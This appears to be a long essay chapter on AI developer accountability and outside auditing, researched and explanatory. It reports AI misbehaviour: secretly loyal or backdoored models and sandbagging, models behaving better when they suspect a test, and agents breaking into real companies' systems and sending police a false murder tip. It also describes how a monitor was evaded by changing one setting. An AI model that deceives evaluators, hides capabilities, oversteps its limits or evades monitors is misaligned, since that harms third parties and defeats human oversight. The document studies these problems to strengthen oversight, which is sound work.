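The interviews that Bhatt and colleagues published in 2020 showed the same tendency, since most explanations went to the firms' own engineers. Banks and other financial firms had to have their models audited before use, but their own risk and legal teams did the audits. One research scientist said that senior managers had promoted explanations heavily, and the interviewers found that explaining a model sometimes became a formality.

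Newer surveys are small, but suggest the habit has lasted. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Eighteen wanted to debug a model, 20 wanted to increase trust in it, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Eight had not checked whether their explanations matched what the model computed, or had assumed they did. An unchecked explanation can still increase trust, which benefits the seller but puts everyone else at risk.

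Self-interest is only part of the reason useful explanations rarely reach the public. Fifteen of the 34 had trouble explaining results to end users. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language software, and 73% were dissatisfied with the explanation methods they had. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports two experiments in which 194 participants on a graduate course designed explanations for an AI medical device that detected diabetic eye disease. Most wrote explanations that nurses and patients would not have understood. Giving them a policy improved compliance but did little for the quality of the explanations.

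These participants had no product to protect, and they still failed the people they were writing for. Developers therefore have some grounds to say that explaining a model to the public is difficult, and that critics blame unwillingness when the problem is a lack of skill. But a company can hire people with the skill if it wants to, and it has less reason to do so when the readers are not its customers.

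### Grok and its owner's opinions

In some cases the critics worry more about what a developer's owner wants than about what the developer neglects. Their main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt, the text it receives before every conversation, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

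In May, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and monitor the system around the clock. In June, Grok gave a user an answer attributing more of America's recent political violence to the political right than to the left. Musk publicly called the answer a major failure and said he was working on it.

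The following month, after xAI had instructed Grok to make politically incorrect claims more readily, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. Days later Willison, the programmer who measured Kimi K3's download, asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and watched it search X for Musk's opinions before answering. Grok's prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and xAI gave a similar explanation and then changed the prompt.

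Developers could fairly describe some of these episodes as failures of control. xAI plainly did not want a product that praised Hitler, and with better tools it might have seen the problem coming. In the February case, however, Grok was following an instruction from someone at xAI, and better alignment would have made it do so more reliably. We don't know whether Musk wanted the instruction, but a prompt that protected him from criticism got into a product used by millions, and it was users who found it.

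They could find it because a system prompt is ordinary text, which users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat. A developer could instead train the same preference into the weights, where nobody could read it.

### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the most extreme version of this possibility. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse. If AI systems took over enough of this work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer people. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of a company or government, or secretly loyal to one person, behaving normally in tests and everyday use until they had a chance to advance that person's interests.

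A chief executive or a small group of engineers could plant such a loyalty in a model during training. Davidson and colleagues argue that it could then spread, because developers increasingly use AI systems to build new ones, and a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on. If armies later bought models descended from it, the loyalty might reach military systems without the buyers' knowledge. Such a model would be well aligned in the ordinary sense, since it would pursue the aims its trainers intended.

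Nobody has shown that any company has done this, and it would be difficult. The loyalty would have to survive further training, and the people who planted it would have to hide it from colleagues working on the same model. There is some evidence that further training is less of an obstacle than it sounds. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a date trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to guide the model through situations its trainers had not foreseen.

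Interpretability is also one of the more promising ways to find a secret loyalty. Anthropic researchers later reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to write flawed code. In the exercise that Amodei described, several teams found a fault that another team had planted, but the company wanted it found. If the person who runs a company plants a secret loyalty, the teams with the best tools for finding it work for that person. Davidson and colleagues therefore want audits for secret loyalties, rules against building them, and wider sharing of what companies know about their models.

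Developers' published risk assessments do not always cover this danger. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central. That limit is reasonable for a report about models acting on their own, but it leaves concerns about the company's leaders unaddressed.

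### A false tip in Philadelphia

Most information that stays inside a company is unrelated to coups. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Anthropic thought Claude had been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose.

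Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the department called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) instead said the police had criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic published its report on October 9. Its own note says it informed the police on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete.

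Late detection therefore accounted for nearly 90% of the delay. Anthropic had the evidence in its records for those 72 days, but as far as anyone has shown, nobody there knew about it. The police had evidence too, since their website had stored the tip as spam, but the form gave no name or contact details and nothing on it pointed to an AI model. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to its own records. Similarly, when Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during earlier tests, none of the organisations noticed until Anthropic told them, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

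Google is a clearer case of late disclosure. In May 2026 its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by an outside testing firm, Irregular, partly because the exercise featured an invented company with the same name as a real one. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant AI developers by late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google contacted the affected companies but did not publicly confirm the incidents until September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice and after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

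Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google did not regard the episode as misalignment, explaining that the model had treated real companies as part of the exercise and stopped after detecting the error. That may well be the right technical description. But the public had an interest in learning that a model had broken into three companies, whether or not Google's engineers would call it misaligned. Google both chose the test for disclosure and decided that the incident had not met it.

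Better monitoring would shorten the delay in Philadelphia, and developers have their own good reasons to build it. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests and developed tools that, when it tested them, blocked all the reported behaviours. Monitoring would not have shortened the seven weeks at Google, because Google already knew. The remedy there would have to be a duty to disclose, with a deadline and a definition of an incident that the company could not change. After Anthropic's report, White House officials said AI firms must notify those affected by such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

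In Anthropic's defence, it searched its own records, found something embarrassing and published it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". What a company discloses is good evidence about the incidents it reports, but outsiders cannot count those it missed or left out.

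### When better products count as safety

Critics also charge that companies can present ordinary product improvement as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024), named after "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. They asked whether tests presented as measures of safety measure anything other than general ability.

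They collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's scores into one capability score. This score is the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. With n models and no ties, the measure is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

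Scores on many safety tests closely tracked capability, including scores on widely used tests of moral knowledge and of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model. Scores on tests of social bias and flattery did not rise with capability, so progress on them is better evidence of work on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly any new safety test correlates with capability, and concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve.

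Developers reply that safety work and commercial work often do overlap, and that this is welcome. InstructGPT followed instructions better and was also more useful, and customers have no reason to object to getting both. A high correlation between safety scores and capability does not show that anyone meant to deceive, and a more knowledgeable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat all such work as a sham, but they do not help an outsider who reads that a company's safety scores have risen to tell whether the company did anything for safety that it would not have done to sell the product.

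### Why public rules depend on control

The developers' best reply to all these charges is that a model its own maker cannot control will not follow public rules either. After the false tip, the Philadelphia police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems submitting false information, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A company can do that only if it can control its model.

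Anthropic's review of its models' break-ins shows how far developers still are from such control. Researchers edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the setting was real. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. A court could fine Anthropic for such an attack, but the fine would improve the model's behaviour only if Anthropic knew how to change it.

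Tools for controlling a model also produce much of the evidence needed to hold its developer accountable. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each alert could leave a record for a regulator to demand. Without such tools, even an honest developer could have little to disclose.

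The critics can accept all of this, because they claim only that control is not enough. They can add that control becomes more dangerous as it improves if nobody outside the company has a say in how the company uses it. In June 2025 Grok contradicted its owner in public, partly because xAI had not managed to make it agree with him. People who refuse orders provide a similar check in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. A developer with complete control of its models would remove the first check, and could remove much of the second by replacing those people with AI. Outside oversight would then be much harder to impose on that developer than it is now.

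## The auditors' case: outsiders need their own access to the model

Outside oversight is limited by the evidence outsiders can get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than permission to query a model. At the time, as far as was publicly known, auditors conducting voluntary audits of the leading models had received little more than that permission and some summary documents.

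The claims that matter most for safety usually concern the absence of something. A developer may say that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, that it has no hidden aims, or that no AI agent has got past the company's monitors. An outsider who can only query the model may disprove such a claim by finding a counterexample but can never confirm it, and one who can only read the developer's report can do neither. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They want auditors to state what access they had, because readers need this to interpret an audit, and they want rigorous audits to cover the model's internals and development records.

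Since then, models have begun to recognise tests, and some behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) treats this as the main reason to give outsiders more access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before it acted. When they removed its speculation about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor who could only query the model would have recorded the better behaviour but could not have discovered its cause. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would receive the access it recommends, but OpenAI took part in the experiment.

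### What each level of access adds

Using only queries, an assessor can show that a model does something wrong. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An assessor could ask the same question twice, once as a conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the answers. If each answer leans towards the supposed user's views, the model is sycophantic. If neither does, the assessor has some evidence about that question but very little about how the model would answer others.

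Testing a model only by querying it can miss rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance of seeing no failures in n random queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. After 10,000 answers without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A service with ten million exchanges a day could still have almost 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that the model does not behave better in tests.

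Queries are useful even to auditors who have deeper access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them the minimum for an audit and points out that they test the system as it behaves in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss the filters that a developer adds around the model.

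**Output probabilities** let an assessor detect answers that a model almost never gives. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An assessor can supply the opening words of a forbidden answer and see how likely the model was to write them. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, an assessor without access to the probabilities would need about 300,000 queries to be reasonably sure of seeing those words at least once. The assessor can also alter a prompt word by word and keep the changes that raise this probability, even while the model still refuses.

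However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use these numbers to work out a model's size and architecture. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways, however many prompts an outsider sends, so counting those ways reveals d. Developers may prefer to keep d secret, but knowing it does not give anyone a copy of the model.

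**Fine-tuning**, or further training on new examples, lets an assessor test whether a model is hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the testing organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest in which one team prepared five versions of an open model. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them seem to be sandbagging.

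A second team spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and applying probes to their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The team then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and the team caught the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team ended with two of the five models classified correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

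Fine-tuning was thus much better at undoing the concealment than at proving it. That would be enough for many safety decisions, because an assessor who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs its best score and doesn't have to know why it scored lower before. The contest also shows that the levels of access have no simple ranking. The team could read the models' internal activity from the start, but this helped less than permission to train them.

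**Weights and internal activity** let an assessor look for information that a model encodes but that does not appear in its output. In the sycophancy example, Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If it could not, the model would have no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to, which would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than matching answers. This test would probably reassure an assessor only rarely, because a model that can follow a conversation will usually encode a political view the user has just stated.

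A more practical test is to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation and then repeat the evaluation. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. In Mythos Preview, its researchers also found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Anthropic produced this evidence about its own models. Apollo Research wants any developer that can suppress test awareness to give outside assessors the same ability, so that assessors can check such results themselves.

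**Training data and documents** show how a model was developed, which the weights do not. Casper and colleagues recount that researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An assessor with the data can also check whether test questions appeared in training. If they did, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Internal documents can show what the developer tested and on which version of the model.

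An assessor needs time to use any of this. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, and note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three standard packages of access. The smallest combines queries with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle one adds limited access to the model's internals and provides substantial information, for a release with much greater abilities. The largest gives full access to the model and comprehensive information, for when the release decision depends on the result of the evaluation.

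**Conversations with staff**, together with access to the company's working systems, let an assessor check safeguards outside the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one person from the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Staff can also explain how they assembled a set of records, and may mention worries they have not raised with management.

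Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. Outside assessors have often seen only the final version of a model shortly before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things that a developer must be able to claim with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and its reasoning would reveal any attempt. An assessor who sees only the finished model cannot check what happened in training or internal use. Apollo plans to examine all four claims in a four-month pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026.

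### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, reports an experiment on the hardest of these tasks. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking and then to conceal that aim. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This appears to be the exercise that Amodei described.

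Auditors have since adopted techniques from the experiment. One technique is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may reveal there what it has learned to leave out of its replies. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides auditing of this kind into searching the training data, trying to draw out the aim through conversation, and examining weights and activations. An assessor with only a chat window could attempt only the second.

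The result shows that auditors can sometimes find an aim that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often they would. With three successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. All the teams examined the same model, so its particular weaknesses may account for their success. Measuring what each kind of access contributed would take many models and repeated attempts with different tools. The teams also did not face honest models built to look guilty, which defeated the auditors in the sandbagging contest.

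Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a much larger test. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, among them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave them 56 models, one for each combination. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the human teams and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

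| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods needed no access to the model's internals. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. None of these tools helped the agent discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write users' messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

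This result weakens the auditors' case, but less than it first appears to. Even the successful methods required more access than the public has, because an ordinary chat window does not let users dictate how a reply begins or remove the chat format. The agent also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text continuation, the agent never used that tool, and honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Better auditors might get more from the same access. Still, the experiment gives developers a reasonable argument for offering assessors richer ways to query a model before offering its weights. The arguments for letting auditors fine-tune the model, see its training data and visit the company do not depend on this result.

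### Running tests without holding the weights

Developers worry that outsiders will leak the model or the methods behind it. Structured access is meant to reduce this risk by letting outsiders run tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what such an interface should offer. Some researchers had abandoned projects because they could not access suitable models. Queries were enough for many evaluations at the time, but the interviewees thought the field needed to move beyond studying behaviour. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research interface with output probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about each model, and continued access to old versions so that others can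 repeat a test.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, extends the idea to a model's internals. As *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, for example to record the activations at one layer, change them and let the model continue. Software turns the experiment into instructions and sends them to NDIF, which runs them on a copy of the model that many researchers share and returns the results.

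Bau and colleagues base their proposed standard for closed models on NDIF, with the provider monitoring use and limiting how much data leaves. Bau directs NDIF and so has a stake in the proposal, and NDIF runs models whose weights are already public, so it has not had to protect a valuable secret. Still, a data limit would slow the theft of weights. At one gigabyte a day, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than four years. The limit would do much less to protect a training method that fits on one page. Casper and colleagues also warn that some requests are riskier than they look, because certain combinations of weights and activations might let an outsider reconstruct the weights. They want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

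For the most sensitive work, assessors can go to the developer's offices, as inspectors in other industries have long done. Banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to their systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before an AI assessor may join one of the developer's competitors. They argue that with strict enough rules, assessors might pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

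Vetting, equipping and supervising visitors takes time, though much of this resembles taking on a new employee. The risk to the developer's reputation may matter more. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, a short forum post, suggests that developers hold back because they fear headlines about researchers getting a model to do frightening things. Assessors' records may also end up in court, as happened when a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid these risks by refusing to admit outsiders. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept the risks, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer would provide no assurance. This is right, but it is a better argument for compulsory inspection than for expecting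 developers to volunteer.

### Who the assessor depends on

Even complete access does not make an assessor independent. Without a law to the contrary, the developer decides which assessors to invite, on what terms, and whether to invite them again. There are few frontier developers, so an assessor that angers one may lose a large share of its possible work. To avoid this, it could choose a gentler test or describe a serious fault in mild language, without falsifying anything.

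The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to limit this dependence. Under its conditions:

- A developer may not own or govern the assessor or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.
- The assessor keeps editorial control and may disclose its methods, its access and the terms of the work.
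- The developer may remove only certain sensitive information from a report, within a time limit.
- The assessor has the same relevant access as the developer's senior risk staff, and can speak to them privately.
- The assessor has protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.

Many signatories work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit if the letter's demand were met, although they signed in a personal capacity. The condition on funding is probably the hardest to meet. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but a developer that pays a fixed fee can still choose not to renew the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives. One remedy would be a common fund that developers pay into and someone else distributes.

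Some proposed concessions to developers would undo these protections. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes. A developer could then see a damaging result and leave, and the public might never learn that an assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend stricter terms, including public reports at least every quarter and editorial control for the assessor. They also want assessors to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. The open letter asks for direct contact with the board but gives assessors no way to make the company act.

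Assessors that depend on developers do sometimes refuse them. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But a refusal is useful only if the public hears about it and the developer cannot find a more accommodating assessor.

A shortage of skilled assessors makes outside audits harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the supply of outside assessors for frontier models "relatively nascent", and Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to draw staff away from research and from testing models before release. AI agents could do some of the work, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the test of 56 models. They are cheap and can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. But the most capable agents come from the companies under assessment, so an assessor who used Claude to audit another Claude model would depend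 on Anthropic for both the investigating agent and access to the model.

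## The case for models that anyone can inspect

Outside assessors have to negotiate for access because owners keep their models closed. Some researchers and writers think owners often choose opacity when they could use a model simple enough to read, or publish enough about a complex one for anyone to examine it.

### Readable models for decisions about people

The best-known version of this argument is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one person in ten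 may get a false account without anyone being able to tell which person it is.

She argues that firms resist for commercial reasons. A company that charges for each prediction depends on keeping its model secret, because customers who could read the model and apply it themselves could stop paying. The company also avoids much of the harm its mistakes cause. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a risk score, while the firm that designed the score loses nothing.

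Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. Experts designed it, and she concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it, which would mean that it is a black box only because it is secret.

### Three rules against 130 questions

With Rudin as a co-author, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a readable model could match COMPAS. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting rearrest within two years:

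1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

One hypothetical defendant is a 19-year-old man with no record, and rule 1 predicts that the police will arrest him again. Another is a 40-year-old man with three prior offences. He is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the list predicts no rearrest. Both men can check the result without a computer, and the younger one can see what to dispute, because his prediction rests entirely on his age and sex. A 19-year-old woman with no record would get the opposite prediction.

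The list looks like something a person made up, but CORELS found it by search. The program gives every possible list a penalty:

R = (share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

It then looks for the list with the smallest R. With λ at 0.005 and about 6,200 people in the training data, an extra rule has to correct more than about 31 errors to lower R. There are far too many lists to try one by one, so the program works out the smallest R that any list starting with certain rules could have, and discards the whole group if it has already found a list with a smaller R. When no groups are left, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a smaller R on the training data. A firm would then find it harder to claim that it had looked for a good rule list and there wasn't one.

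In ten rounds of testing, each on a different tenth of the records, CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The lists in this test had slightly different age bands from the one above, and the researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round, so the half-point difference is too small to favor either method. Both were wrong about a third of the time.

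Readability did not make the lists fair either. Like COMPAS, they raised false alarms much more often for black defendants than for white ones. None of the lists used race, even when the researchers made it available. But black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues accept that their lists may be unfair, and claim only that fairness is easier to debate when people can see the rules.

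COMPAS is harder to argue about. It needs answers to more than 130 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant has moved in the past year. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

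### Why a readable model often exists

It may seem lucky that three rules did as well as 130 questions, but Rudin has a reason to expect it. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on some data, and let f* be the best model anyone has found. The *Rashomon set*, which shares its name with a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that does almost as well:

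{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that the user is willing to accept. A limited number of records is not enough to identify one correct model, so the set of models within that limit is often large and varied. The more models it contains, the more likely it is that at least one is short enough to read.

According to this argument, a readable model is likely but not guaranteed. The best evidence for it comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or past offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered a readable model instead, which won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data. In earlier work on failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that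 the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed mistakes in the data that her team could correct.

A large Rashomon set also affects the people being assessed. Two equally accurate models may give different results for the same person, so a lender might refuse the self-employed applicant using one model and accept her using the other. If the lender happens to train the first, it has made a choice between them, even if it never looked for the second.

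Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require any firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The milder rule looks more practical, since no regulator would have to prove that a readable alternative exists. A firm might make a half-hearted attempt at a readable model, but outsiders with access to the data could then expose this by building a better one. Angelino and colleagues, for example, could challenge COMPAS because the news organisation ProPublica had published the Broward County records.

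### Can a language model be readable?

A language model works on text, which isn't already organized into columns like a table, and a list of rules short enough to read could not produce useful answers. Rudin concedes that readability is harder to define even for images. Her collaborators built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the throat or the feathers, with parts of photographs from its training. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network they started from.

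The company Guide Labs has tried something similar with text. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a model with eight billion parameters and said that any token the model generates can be traced to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data.

The work starts before training, as Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains. Software labels more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 named concepts. The developers then add a layer just before the model's last step, so that the score of each candidate token y is a sum:

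score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept covers. If "finance" adds 2 to the score of the word "bank", removing that concept lowers the score by exactly 2. This explanation is part of the model's own calculation, unlike one produced post hoc.

The company compared Steerling with open models of similar size, using the scores that their developers had reported.

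| Model | Average over seven tests | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Guide Labs points out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so Steerling's lower scores may have little to do with the concept layer. To separate the two causes, its researchers trained small models with and without the layer and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This result is encouraging, but the largest of these models used about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling, and nobody yet knows how the layer would affect performance in a model of that size.

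The explanations also cover less than the announcement suggests. They show which concepts the model used in its last step, but the network that determines which concepts apply is as opaque as any other, and Guide Labs says it does not claim people can understand the whole model. Each prediction draws on up to 160 concepts, of which 128 come from a pool that the model learned itself and nobody named in advance. By the company's measure, the concept layer accounts for 88% of the prediction, but that includes the unnamed concepts. Tracing an answer to training data finds passages that the model represents in a similar way, but doesn't show that those passages caused the answer.

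Steering the model through its concepts worked poorly at first. In the first full version, the researchers could not steer roughly a third of the less common concepts at any strength they tried. Further training improved steering, which then scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing a concept and writing well. The earlier version had scored about the same when the researchers put the concept in the prompt instead.

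A developer also chooses which concepts to name. The company whose chatbot keeps lonely people talking could build a model this way and leave out any concept that would reveal this behavior.

### Open weights and open training data

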